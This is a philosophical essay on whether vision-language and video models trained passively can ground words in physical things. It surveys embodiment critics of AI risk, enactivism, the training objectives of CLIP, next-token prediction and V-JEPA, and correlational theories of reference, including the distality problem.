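# Whether learning from images and video without acting can ground an AI system in the physical world

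## What embodiment critics claim and how models learn from images and video

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from text together with images, and often video. It may process millions of photographs of cups in training without ever holding one. If someone shows it a picture of a cup half over the edge of a table and asks what a nudge would do, it will usually output the right answer, that the cup would fall and perhaps break. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the word "cup" in that answer refers to cups, as it would if a person had answered, or is a string of letters that only the human reader connects to cups.

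Grounding is the usual name for the connection between a word or an internal state and the thing in the world it is about. Grounding matters for AI safety because some critics hold that a system without a body cannot mean anything by words for physical things. They infer that it also cannot pursue goals about those things, and that fears of a machine pursuing such goals against human interests are therefore misplaced. One reply is that some models learn from pictures. These models have no limbs, but the pictures record light reflected by physical objects, such as cups.

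### The dictionary and the camera

The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the standard illustration in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Suppose you had to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. You would look up a word, find other words you do not know, look those up, and never learn what any of them means. If you already speak another language, the task is very hard but perhaps possible, since code-breakers do something similar by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. If you speak no language, Harnad thinks it is impossible, and adding all of Chinese literature to the dictionary would not help. He put the AI programs of the time in this last position, because they manipulated symbols according to shape and any meaning in their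 output depended on the people who read it.

Harnad's own solution starts from the senses. A horse (the distal object, out in the world) casts a shape on the retina (the proximal pattern, on the sensor). Harnad proposed that a system keep analog copies of such patterns, which would let it tell two inputs apart, and learn to detect the features that horse patterns share and that mule and donkey patterns lack. The name "horse" then attaches to the detector's output. Once the system has detectors for "horse" and "stripes", it can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and could recognize a zebra the first time it saw one. Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the detectors from sensory patterns paired with feedback about their names.

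That would nearly serve today as a specification for training a network on labelled photographs. Harnad even left movement aside, assuming that his account of sensory grounding would generalize to motor skills, though he expected motor grounding to matter just as much. Defenders of learning from pictures can therefore fairly cite him in partial support. But he also wrote that a stored sensory pattern no more means its object "than the image in a camera does", and he traced the link between detector and object partly to a history of behavior toward such objects. His most demanding test for a grounded system, the Total Turing Test, includes manipulating things as well as naming and describing them.

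The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, found a gap in this solution. Linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog gives what they call sensorimotor grounding, a link between a word or concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system. But the stored image is one more internal state, and nothing so far has made the image about dogs. What the dictionary learner lacks is referential grounding: the connection in virtue of which a state is about a particular thing or kind, independently of anyone's interpretation. The word "Paris" has it, and so, arguably, does a map of Paris. Modern networks compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, where older programs used symbols, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this changes nothing by itself. The merry-go-round of symbols becomes a carousel of numbers. (Their way off it runs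 through the history that selected a system's states, and they hold that images do not secure reference on their own.)

Therefore, if a model that learns from pictures refers to cups, something more than their being picture-like must connect its internal states to cups. Embodiment critics have a view about what that connection must be.

### From missing bodies to missing danger

Put briefly, the argument from embodiment against AI risk runs like this:

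1. A system can pursue goals about physical things, and be dangerous in that way, only if it has internal states that are about physical things.
2. A state is about physical things only if it grew out of sensorimotor engagement with them: the system sensed such things, moved among them or handled them, and sensed the result.
3. Current AI systems have had no such engagement.

It follows that current AI systems cannot pursue goals about physical things, and so there is no danger that they will. The argument is valid. The best-known critics each accept some version of part of it, though most replace premise 2 with a stronger claim, and they draw rather different conclusions about risk.

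Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, comes closest to making the critics' whole case. He calls embodiment "a generalized variant of the symbol grounding problem" and explains it with the living cell. Genes code for enzymes, and enzymes are the physical machinery that reads the genes, so the cell's "software" keeps building its own "hardware". Computer designers instead keep the two as separate as they can. Jaeger argues that an algorithm exists in a small world of formatted data and well-defined problems. A camera only encodes more data into that world, a robot arm only decodes commands from it, and people have to supply both interfaces. To escape that world, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware in the service of its own goals. Jaeger sees no prospect of that soon and concludes that an unaligned general AI on the loose is "an extremely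 unlikely scenario". He still worries about narrow systems that deceive people and change how they behave, and he calls regulation urgent.

This requirement is much stronger than premise 2. If Jaeger is right, neither seeing cups nor handling them matters, and a household robot that had washed dishes for ten years would be no better off than a program that captions photographs. Jaeger therefore needs to explain why aboutness should depend on who built the sensor. A person with a cochlear implant hears through an interface that engineers built, yet what they hear is presumably still about things in the world, such as doorbells. Jaeger could answer that the person as a whole remains a self-building organism and that the implant's signals get their meaning from that. Perhaps so, but then the argument depends entirely on being alive, and it is no longer clear what embodiment in the ordinary sense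 adds.

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), their latest statement, bases the argument mainly on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, when the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. They give the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chances. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But one gambler who keeps playing typically loses about 5% a round, because the typical growth factor is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or about 0.949. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are also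 non-ergodic, so no training set can be an adequate sample of what a model will later encounter. They treat talk of machines that "switch off" mankind as hyperbole.

That argument doesn't depend on grounding and would count equally against a machine with a body. If it is sound, it shows that good results in training don't guarantee how a system will behave in new conditions, which seems an odd reason to feel safe.

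Landgrebe and Smith (2023) did address grounding in an exchange with Anders Søgaard, who had described a machine with a radio and a camera that learns what words refer to. In *Why machines do not understand*, they objected that Søgaard was supposing the machine to have a will, and therefore a consciousness, that motivates it to understand the world. This reverses the order in premise 1 of the numbered argument, where a system needs reference before it can have goals about cups. Landgrebe and Smith hold that a system needs something like a goal before it can have reference, and they deny that machines will ever have wills. But training adjusts a network's weights whether or not anything motivates the network, and their objection assumes that reference can't come out of that process, which is the point in dispute with Søgaard.

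Ragnar Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, accepts that human-level AI is impossible. He also claims that a computer "is not in the world", and so cannot in principle distinguish an object from a representation of it. From this he infers that chatbots will always be unreliable. But he rejects the reassurance that Landgrebe and Smith offer. He is concerned about what technology does to the people who use it, which he calls the degeneration effect. One can believe that machines lack grounding and still not be reassured, because the reassurance covers only harm from a machine pursuing its own goals.

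Harnad's own view gives another reason to doubt Premise 1. He regarded grounding as a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general. If ungrounded symbols produce all the performance an engineer wants, he saw no reason to demand that they mean anything. Someone could likewise argue that a system's symbols need not mean anything for its performance to be dangerous.

One reply to premise 2 is to train models on images and video. These models have received a great deal of second-hand sensory input but have not moved anything, so the reply depends on the claim that the sensory half of sensorimotor engagement is enough. Enactivists deny this because they hold that perceiving itself depends on knowing how sensory input changes as one moves. Whether premise 1 is true is a separate question. The reply also does not answer Jaeger or Landgrebe and Smith, because no amount of images or video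 could meet the conditions they set.

### How three kinds of model learn

Whether sensing without acting is enough depends partly on what these models learn from images, which depends on their training task. Most models use one of three kinds of training.

The simplest to state is contrastive training on images and text. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training proceeds in batches of N image-caption pairs, mostly from the web. For image i and caption j, the score sᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, divided by a number called the temperature that sets how sharply differences count. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average of two parts:

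image-to-text loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

text-to-image loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) )

In words, the image-to-text part treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the N captions as options, and the text-to-image part does the reverse. Take a batch of three pairs, with invented scores:

| | "a cup on a desk" | "a dog on a beach" | "a bridge at night" |
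|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the cup | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| photo of the dog | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| photo of the bridge | 0 | 1 | 3 |

For the cup photo the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the right caption gets a probability of 20.1/23.8, or 0.84, and the loss is −log 0.84 = 0.17. The dog photo has a probability of 0.67 and a loss of 0.41, and the bridge photo has the same loss as the cup photo, 0.17. The average over the rows is 0.25. The same calculation down the columns gives 0.27, and the loss for the batch is the mean of the two, 0.26. If the networks gave every pair the same score, every probability would be a third and the loss would be log 3, about 1.10. Each training step changes the weights of both networks to raise the scores on the diagonal and lower the rest. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs from a collection of 400 million.

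This loss depends only on how well the networks can match captions to pictures within a batch. If the other pictures show dogs and bridges, a pale curved shape with a handle is enough to identify the cup. A cup's weight, or whether it would hold water, affects the loss only as far as captions mention it and pictures provide evidence of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the result as distributional semantics across two media. Language models learn similar vectors for words that appear in similar contexts, and these networks learn similar vectors for a picture and a phrase that tend to appear together.

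CLIP can score how well a caption fits an image but cannot answer a question about it. For that, developers attach an image network to a language model. The image network cuts the picture into patches and produces a vector for each one. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. A small connecting network converts these vectors to the format the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes them like 576 extra words in front of the question. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, note that most multimodal systems work this way, turning images, sound and even robot actions into tokens, the units a language model computes with, before a language backbone processes them.

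The training task is usually next-word prediction. With image tokens x₁ to xₘ and a text of words w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | x₁ … xₘ, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Suppose the picture shows a blue cup and the text reads "The cup is blue". At the last word, the loss is small if the model gave "blue" a high probability and large if it put most of the probability on "red". The correction passes back through the language model and the connecting network, and in some recipes into the image network too. Because the loss measures only errors in predicting words, the picture affects what the model learns to the extent that it makes the next word easier to predict. It has little effect when the preceding words already make that word obvious. Later stages of training usually add questions with approved answers, and ratings of the model's own answers by people or other models.

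A model can learn to predict video without any text. In the simplest version, a network receives the first frames of a clip and outputs the next one, and the loss is the squared difference between predicted and actual pixels. This works poorly when more than one future is possible. Suppose a cup wobbling on a ledge is equally likely to fall to the left or the right. A pixel on the left will be white (1) if the cup lands there and black (0) if it does not. Predicting a value q gives an average loss of ½(1 − q)² + ½q², which is lowest at q = ½. The best prediction is therefore a gray cup on both sides, which never happens. Generative video models avoid this problem by learning to sample. In the common diffusion method, developers add noise to real clips and train a network to remove it, given a text or some opening frames. To generate a video, the network starts from pure noise and produces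 one sharp future, with the cup on one side or the other.

Another way around is to give up predicting pixels. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, such as V-JEPA from Meta, an encoder network turns the visible parts of a clip into vectors, and a predictor network estimates the vectors of the parts that the training procedure has hidden. A second copy of the encoder, which processes the complete clip, supplies the targets. The loss is the distance between estimate and target:

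L = ‖ P(E(visible part), position of hidden part) − E′(hidden part) ‖

Here E is the encoder, P the predictor and E′ the second copy of the encoder. If both encoders output the same vector for everything, the loss is zero but the model has learned nothing. To prevent this, training corrects only E and P, and the weights of E′ follow those of E as a slow moving average. This design lets the encoder drop unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves behind the cup, and keep what helps with prediction from one moment to the next, such as where the cup is. Whether it keeps anything that could be called a representation of a cup is an empirical question.

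### What counts as learning without action

All three methods are cases of passive training, which means learning from data that others collected, where nothing the learner does changes what it sees next. More exactly, let xₜ be the item the learner receives at step t and aₜ its output at that step. Training is passive when

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ, a₁ … aₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ)

so that, given what has come in so far, the learner's outputs make no difference to what comes in next. If the captioning model outputs "red" for the blue cup, its weights change, but the next picture is the one that was coming anyway. A child who pushes a cup off a high chair is in another situation, because the push decides what she sees and hears a second later. The definition concerns the learner alone. The people who held the cameras moved about a good deal, and chose what to film.

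Some training is hard to classify as passive or active. When people rate a model's answers and developers train on the ratings, the answers affect the feedback, so that stage is not strictly passive. But the answers don't move a physical object or give the model a new view of one. Vision-language-action models are harder to classify. They learn from images, language and recorded robot actions, and their output controls a robot. If the recordings show other operators at work and the model learns to copy them, its training is passive by this definition, even though the data includes actions. The training stops being passive once the robot learns from its own attempts.

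"Without action" describes a way of learning, and many products that began that way now act. In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series of the company Physical Intelligence as systems whose training links perception, action and success. They also mention language models that run code, use tools and sometimes act in the physical world. In 2023, Jaeger expected algorithms to keep relying on human beings to mediate their effect on the world, and that part of his case is now out of date. But a system can act in use without having learned by acting. A shopping agent that orders a cup affects the world, though everything it has learned about cups may still come from pictures and words that people put online.

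## The enactivist case that perception requires action

Enactivism is the family of views on which perceiving and thinking consist in, or depend on, a living agent's active dealings with its surroundings. The name goes back to *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Enactivists doubt that an agent could learn anything about cups from pictures alone, though most people would grant that it could. They think this view of learning gets perception wrong even in people. Two logically independent arguments in this tradition bear on models that learn from video. The first is that seeing a thing involves knowing how the view of it would change if you moved. The second is that things have meaning only for a system that must keep itself going, and for which an encounter can go well or badly.

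### The plate that looks elliptical

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, introduce the argument about movement with a story. Engineers are steering a remote-controlled vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster scrambles the control cable. The screens and dials stop making sense, and the levers no longer do what they did. The engineers can recover by moving the levers and watching how the panel changes. O'Regan, a psychologist, and Noë, a philosopher, think the brain is in much the same position, because nothing in a nerve signal marks it as coming from the eye or the ear. The senses differ instead in how their signals change with movement. When you walk forward, the image on your retina expands, and when you blink, it goes blank. Blinking has no effect on sounds, but turning your head changes the delay between a sound reaching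 one ear and the other. O'Regan and Noë call these regularities sensorimotor contingencies.

Objects also have their own contingencies. O'Regan and Noë mention a patient who was blind from birth with cataracts until surgery, and who was then surprised by how much a round coin changed shape when it turned. They propose that an object's visible shape is the set of all the distortions it would undergo as the object and the viewer moved relative to each other, and that the brain codes shape as the laws governing those distortions.

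Noë developed the idea in the book *Action in Perception* (2004), which uses the example of a round plate on a table. From an angle the plate projects an ellipse onto the retina, yet you see it as round. A little geometry shows what there is to know here. Suppose you are far enough away to ignore the narrowing of the plate's far side. If your line of sight makes an angle θ with a line standing straight up from the plate, the height of the ellipse divided by its width is cos θ. At 60° that is 0.5. But an oval dish half as high as it is wide, propped up to face you, also has a ratio of 0.5. The two outlines match until you raise your head and look from higher up:

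| | first view | 30° higher | 60° higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| round plate lying on the table | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| oval dish facing the first view | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

On Noë's account, you see the plate as round because you see an ellipse and understand that it would change as in the top row. The apparent shape "would vary as a function of one's (possible or actual) movements" (quoted from the book in Briscoe 2008), and seeing the plate includes understanding this. The understanding is practical and mostly goes unnoticed. You can see only the front of a tomato, but it looks like a solid object because you know that a slight movement would bring more of it into view.

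Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, contrasts this account with the common view that moving is to seeing as carrying a camera is to taking a photograph. Carrying the camera gets it to the right spot, but the picture would be the same however it got there. Noë thinks this view is wrong about sight in people and animals, but it accurately describes how a vision-language model is trained, using images from cameras that other people carried.

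The theory comes nearest to an account of grounding in its treatment of straight lines. If you move your eye along a long straight line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors, so the signal doesn't change. O'Regan and Noë point out that this would hold even if someone had scrambled the optic nerve, since it doesn't depend on how the brain encodes the line. A system could therefore detect straightness in the world without anyone telling it what its internal code stands for, which is close to what Coelho Mollo and Millière's carousel of numbers lacks. But the system has to register that the eye moved, because the signal also stays the same when the eye is at rest.

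### What perception might need action for

People who say that perception requires action may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims differ a great deal in strength.

The mildest claim, which nobody disputes, is that acting improves perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) gives the examples of turning around to see what is behind you and walking about sniffing to find the source of a smell. This claim implies that a model trained on video is at a disadvantage, because it cannot look behind a cup if the person filming didn't. Footage from enough angles would make up for much of that, and the claim leaves open whether the model's states are about cups.

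A stronger claim is that a creature must act to develop perception at all. Noë holds that only a creature that moves itself can test, and so learn, how its movements change what it senses. He cites an experiment in which one kitten walked and carried another along, and only the one that walked came to see depth normally. The psychologist Richard Held made a similar argument about adults. He had people wear prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Some moved a hand back and forth in view, while others had their hand moved at the same rate by the experimenters. Held reported that only the people who moved their own hands adapted.

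The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later studies in which people adapted when someone else moved them, and even when they did not move at all, as long as there was a conspicuous mismatch between where they saw a limb and where they felt it. People can feel a limb's position more accurately when they move it themselves, so Held's active subjects may simply have had better information about the mismatch. If so, action is an excellent source of data, but other sources might replace it. These results are limited evidence about how perception develops, because the adults in all these studies had been moving and looking for decades and were adjusting an ability they already had. Even if the claim about development is right, it is about how animals learn. Whether a network can extract the same regularities from millions of hours of other people's footage is a separate empirical question.

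The strongest claim is that action is part of perception itself. On this view, perceiving partly consists of having and using sensorimotor knowledge, and a creature without that knowledge would have sensations but perceive nothing. Noë calls this condition experiential blindness and finds it in people who put on distorting goggles. One subject, K, reported that walls suddenly slanted toward the road, houses seemed to topple and a truck began to bend. The light reaching K's eyes was sharp and carried as much information as before. The goggles changed only how the image shifted as K moved, and Noë concludes that K at first partly failed to see.

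K's report also counts somewhat against the conclusion critics of AI would like to draw from it. K still recognized the bending object as a truck. Noë accepts this and explains that the goggles disturb only the contingencies that concern spatial layout. Still, K lost a good deal of sensorimotor knowledge, and whatever connected K's thoughts to trucks seems to have remained intact.

If the strongest claim is true, and perception requires knowledge about the perceiver's own movements, a video-trained model does not perceive at all, and more video won't help. But this claim is about perception, and the argument from embodiment needs a conclusion about reference. People today refer to electrons and Napoleon without having perceived either. An enactivist can reply that such reference depends on other words, which refer to things somebody has perceived. That seems reasonable to me, but it needs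 a separate argument, because a theory of visual experience doesn't establish it.

### Whether the knowledge has to come from moving

One objection is that a creature could have this knowledge without acting. The numbers in the table follow from geometry, so the creature might be born knowing how the ellipse would widen, or might learn it from a film that somebody shot while getting up from a chair. If seeing requires only the knowledge, then it does not seem to require action.

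Noë (2008), in a second *Précis of Action In Perception*, accepts much of this. He denies that his view makes seeing depend on moving. People need to move their eyes, but they can also see something in a time too short for any movement. He also denies that seeing is the ability to guide action. He had earlier discussed patients with optic ataxia, who cannot reach accurately for an object but can report its position and orientation, and he does not think they contradict his theory. He thinks the same of paralyzed people, because a perceiver needs only to understand how movement would change what they see, and paralyzed people still understand this.

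Noë does insist that the understanding is know-how, and he doubts that a completely inert being could have it. In one hypothetical case, a person is deaf and blind and has lost all sense of their body's position and movement, so they cannot act, but their skin still registers touch. If someone pressed a warm spoon against this person's thigh, Noë suspects that they would feel only warmth, without feeling it on their thigh, and would perhaps guess that something outside was causing it.

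The suspicion is plausible, but the example removes too much at once, because the imagined person has lost sight and hearing as well as movement. One warm patch of skin provides very little information. The relevant comparison for video-trained models is an inert being that receives a rich, changing view of the world as someone else carries it around. It is much less clear that such a being would have only bare sensation.

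Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, distinguishes two kinds of contingency. Some are constraints that follow from physics, such as the scene moving down when you look up. They hold for any agent with the same kind of sensor. Others are habits, which extend over time and depend on what the agent does. For example, a fielder can catch a fly ball by running so that its image rises at a constant speed and grows at a constant rate. Footage from a moving camera contains the visual half of the constraints, though usually no record of how the camera moved, and it contains none of the viewer's own habits. Suppose that a model, given a camera movement, can correctly produce the resulting view of plates and dishes it has never encountered. It has at least the information in the table, and it doesn't look that information up as a theorem. Noë could still say that the movements are not the model's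 own. But he has allowed that perceivers need not move, so to dismiss the model he would have to show that it lacks the understanding, not just that it has never moved.

### The criticism of passive AI

Several researchers have used these ideas to criticize current AI, usually without claiming that action is part of what perception is. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) start from the theory that the brain is a generative model, one that predicts its own sensory input. The brain resembles generative AI in that respect, but they say an organism's model also has to predict and control the sensory results of the organism's own actions. Organisms can therefore test their best models by intervening in the world, whereas generative AI systems learn "passive" models. They argue that this testing is essential to developing genuine understanding. Because that is a claim about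 development, evidence could overturn it.

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, compare how people and robot models come to understand a request to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. A person first learns what fragile things are like by handling them, and later attaches the word "fragile" to that experience. Robot models mostly start with language and then connect vision and movement to it.

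One of their five neural examples concerns how an animal distinguishes the sensory effects of its own movements from changes in the world. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also sends a copy of the command, or of its expected sensory effects, to the sensory areas. If the eye moves 10° to the right, the image of a stationary cup shifts 10° to the left. Adding the copy of the command (+10) to the shift (−10) gives 0, so the cup stayed where it was. If the image shifts only 4° to the left during the same eye movement, the sum is +10 − 4 = +6, so the cup must have moved 6° to the right. A model watching a film receives the shifts but no copy of any command, so it has no command value to add to them.

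A system watching video may not need a movement signal to tell that an object has moved. If a cup shifts by 4° in the frame while everything else shifts by 10°, the difference shows that the cup moved relative to its background. Human vision may rely on something similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people overlook displacements of up to 30% of the size of an eye movement, which would be odd if the brain accurately subtracted the eye's movement from the shift in the image. On a rival theory, the visual system looks for a few landmark objects near where the eye lands and treats the world as stable if it finds them. This method fails when the whole view moves together, as when the train beside yours pulls away. Comparisons within a film also can't show the viewer that it caused a change, because the viewer has no effect on what happens in the film.

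Another example from Pezzulo and colleagues only partly supports the enactivist case. Grid cells, in a brain region next to the hippocampus, fire at regularly spaced points as a rat crosses a room, and together they maintain an estimate of its position. Pezzulo and colleagues stress that action aligns this internal map with the actual room, but they also report that grid-cell activity can precede any experience of navigating. The animal is born with much of the structure and has to calibrate it, so not all of the knowledge comes from its own movements. They write that it is unclear whether mainly passive training of AI will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners may end up with similar representations of some domains, such as space.

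In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) object to the idea that video generators come to understand physics by observation alone. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They borrow an example from Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in which a system that has learned how traffic lights behave may predict the sequence of colors perfectly without understanding how anyone could change it. If the light breaks, or someone needs to stop the traffic or trigger the crossing signal, the system "has nothing to fall back on". An enactive system could intervene and explore. Rafiee and Sutton call this a difference of kind, not of accuracy.

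The example is not decisive, because street footage also shows broken lights, police officers waving cars through, and pedestrians pressing buttons and waiting. A model might learn something from this about the effects of pressing the button, though how much depends partly on the difference between observing and intervening. Most drivers have never repaired a traffic light either, but they have pressed other buttons all their lives, and an enactivist can fairly say that they rely on that experience. The dispute is then about transfer, specifically whether a learner needs some interventions of its own before it can make use of other people's.

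### Meaning for a system that can fail

The argument from life requires much more than movement. Thompson, Ezequiel Di Paolo and others start, much as Jaeger does, from the fact that an organism continually produces and repairs itself. It dies if it stops, which gives it a stake in what it meets. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024, revised March 2026) uses the example of a bacterium, whose metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Some chemicals keep the metabolism running and others destroy it, so things can be good or bad for the bacterium because of how it is made. It changes its own behavior accordingly, for example by swimming toward sugar.

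Some enactivists set three conditions for being an agent. The system must produce or sustain itself as an individual, its norms must arise from that process, and it must be the main source of its interaction with the environment. The process can involve habits as well as metabolism. In their view, a person is also a network of habits that sustains itself, and a philosopher's wish to write a good paper is part of an identity that writing helps to maintain.

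Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail the test. People and machines maintain the models from outside, so the models don't risk disintegrating if they act badly, and the loss function that shaped them is external to their operation. The models only partly fail the last condition. A bare model responds to a prompt and stops, but an agent built on it with memory, planning and tools is more of a source of what it does. Barandiaran and Almendros also write that a language model never realizes its mistake unless someone prompts it. That fits poorly with their own description of reasoning models, whose developers build planning and self-evaluation into them. They think it is too early to judge robots that run on such models.

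Adding images, video or robot arms to a system does not help it meet these conditions. Rafiee and Sutton show this in discussing reinforcement learning, which they favor. They ask whether a system can evaluate its own behavior, and whether the standard it uses is its own. A network learning from labeled data does neither. A reinforcement learner can judge how well it did over a long stretch of activity, but people still wrote the reward. They say they do not know what self-maintenance would be for a machine, and suggest battery charge, intact hardware or learned competence as candidates. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) suggests that a drive to minimize expected free energy (roughly, to avoid states that would surprise the agent) could give an artificial agent norms of its own. It also raises the worry that, without a material body, such an agent would only model autonomy rather than have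 it.

Referring to something seems different from having it matter to you, since an astronomer can refer to a galaxy that will never affect anyone's survival. Enactivists' best answer is that reference requires the possibility of error. If a useless molecule sets off the same swimming as sugar, the bacterium has got something wrong by a standard that comes from its own need for food, whereas a rock rolling downhill never gets anything wrong. This is a good reason to want norms in a theory of reference, but it doesn't show that only self-maintenance can supply them. Training also sorts a network's outputs into better and worse. Enactivists reject that standard because it is external to the network, while defenders of the selection view think a history of correction can be enough.

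Barandiaran and Almendros, like Fjelland, do not treat their conclusion about agency as reassuring. They warn that people who dismiss language models as mere statistical processors overlook what the systems can do, including the danger they pose to society. They describe a language model as "a library-that-talks" and say that training on human writing has given its output the structure of purposeful activity, though the model has no purpose of its own.

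## The case that perceptual correlation is enough for reference

A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because light from Judy's face produced it. The philosopher Dennis Stampe used cases like this in 1977 to argue that representation depends more on causes than on likeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* starts its history of the subject with him. The correlation view applies the same idea to states inside a perceiver. If dogs reliably produce a certain state in the right way, the state is about dogs, even if the perceiver has never chased or fed one.

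### Two accounts that leave out action

Almost all the difficulty lies in the words "in the right way". Fred Dretske's answer, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), uses the idea of information. As Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, summarize it, a state B has the content X only if

Pr(X | B) = 1 > Pr(X)

So X is certain once the state occurs, and was not certain before. Roughly, X must also be the most specific thing the state guarantees. A state that guarantees a dog is present also guarantees that an animal is present, but its content is "dog".

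If the state guarantees a dog, it seems that it could never be wrong, yet people do mistake foxes for dogs at dusk. Dretske therefore applied the condition to a learning period, in which a teacher shows the pupil real dogs in good light and keeps foxes and stuffed dogs away. If a fox sets off the state after the lessons end, the pupil is mistaken. Jerry Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning stops. He added that a fox on the last day of lessons would have set off the state too, so one could equally say that the pupil had learned "dog or fox". The first objection has less force against a neural network, since its developers know when they stopped changing the weights, but the second still applies. Web photographs also include the toys and foxes that the teacher would have kept away, so the probability that a dog is present when the state occurs is unlikely to reach 1 even during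 training.

Fodor's own theory drops the teacher. A state means "dog" if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because dogs do, and dogs do not cause it because the other thing does.
3. This dependence holds at a single time. It is not a matter of which link came first.

Under asymmetric dependence, foxes set off the state that means "dog" only because dogs set it off and foxes look like dogs. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivate at a bell only because they first salivated at food, even though their salivation doesn't mean food.

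Neither account requires the perceiver to act. A perceiver may have to turn its head before a dog can affect it, but a fixed camera in the right place would meet the conditions equally well. If either account is right, passive training is not in itself an obstacle to reference.

### Dogs or dog-like pixels

Suppose a state in an image network fires for 95% of dog pictures and 2% of other pictures, and a tenth of all pictures show dogs. Out of 1,000 pictures, 100 show dogs, and the state fires for 95 of them. It also fires for 18 of the other 900. Since 95 of the 113 firings are for dogs, the probability that a picture shows a dog rises from 10% to 84% when the state fires. This falls short of the certainty Dretske requires, but a correlation theorist with a less strict standard could accept the link as reliable.

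But the state correlates better with something other than dogs. After training, the pixel values alone normally determine whether the state fires. Some set of pixel arrays therefore makes it fire, and we can call membership in that set the dog-like pattern. All 113 pictures have this pattern, and none of the others do.

| | Dog | Dog-like pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of it when the state fires | 84% | 100% |
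| Probability that the state fires when it is present | 95% | 100% |
| Rise in its probability when the state fires | 74 points | 89 points |

If a system's internal state refers to whatever it correlates with best, then it refers to the pattern on the sensor (the proximal cause) rather than the thing in the world that produced the pattern (the distal cause). Philosophers call this the distality problem.

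It may look as if the example cheats, since the pattern is defined to fit the state. But Roche and Sober prove a much more general result. They assume that the dog affects the state only through the pattern, so that once you know whether the pattern is present, learning whether there is a dog tells you nothing more about whether the state will fire. It follows that

Pr(fires | dog) = Pr(pattern | dog) × Pr(fires | pattern) + Pr(no pattern | dog) × Pr(fires | no pattern)

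The right-hand side is a weighted average of a high number, Pr(fires | pattern), and a low one, so it is below the high number unless every dog produces the pattern. Here it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

Roche and Sober tested eight ways of fixing content by probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. A good theory has to assign the content "dog" rather than the pattern, and "dog" rather than "dog or fox", so that mistakes are possible. None of the theories meets both requirements. A further measure, which squares the probabilities, meets both, but they find it "rather strange-looking" and show that it fails a slightly harder test. They do not conclude that the approach is hopeless. Allowing for mistakes is easy enough on its own. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out that if content requires only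 a positive correlation, a state can occur when its content is false.

The distality problem also arises for people. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that informational theories misidentify how far back along the causal chain the represented thing lies. One of their examples is a brain area that responds to faces. Its activity normally correlates at least as well with earlier activity in the thalamus as with faces, though nobody supposes that it represents the thalamus. So the problem gives no reason to grant reference to people and deny it to networks. It does show that reference requires something besides correlation, and the question is then whether a trained network can have it.

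### Constancy across viewpoints

A dog looks different from the side, from the front and in the shade. Suppose the state's firings divide equally among twenty such looks. When the state fires, each look has a probability of 5% and a dog has a probability of 84%, so a dog is more probable than any single look. A referee suggested a reply along these lines to Roche and Sober, who answered that a dog may still be less probable than the combined candidate "one of these looks", which has a probability of 100% in this example. A rule that picks the most probable candidate will also favor "dog or fox" over "dog".

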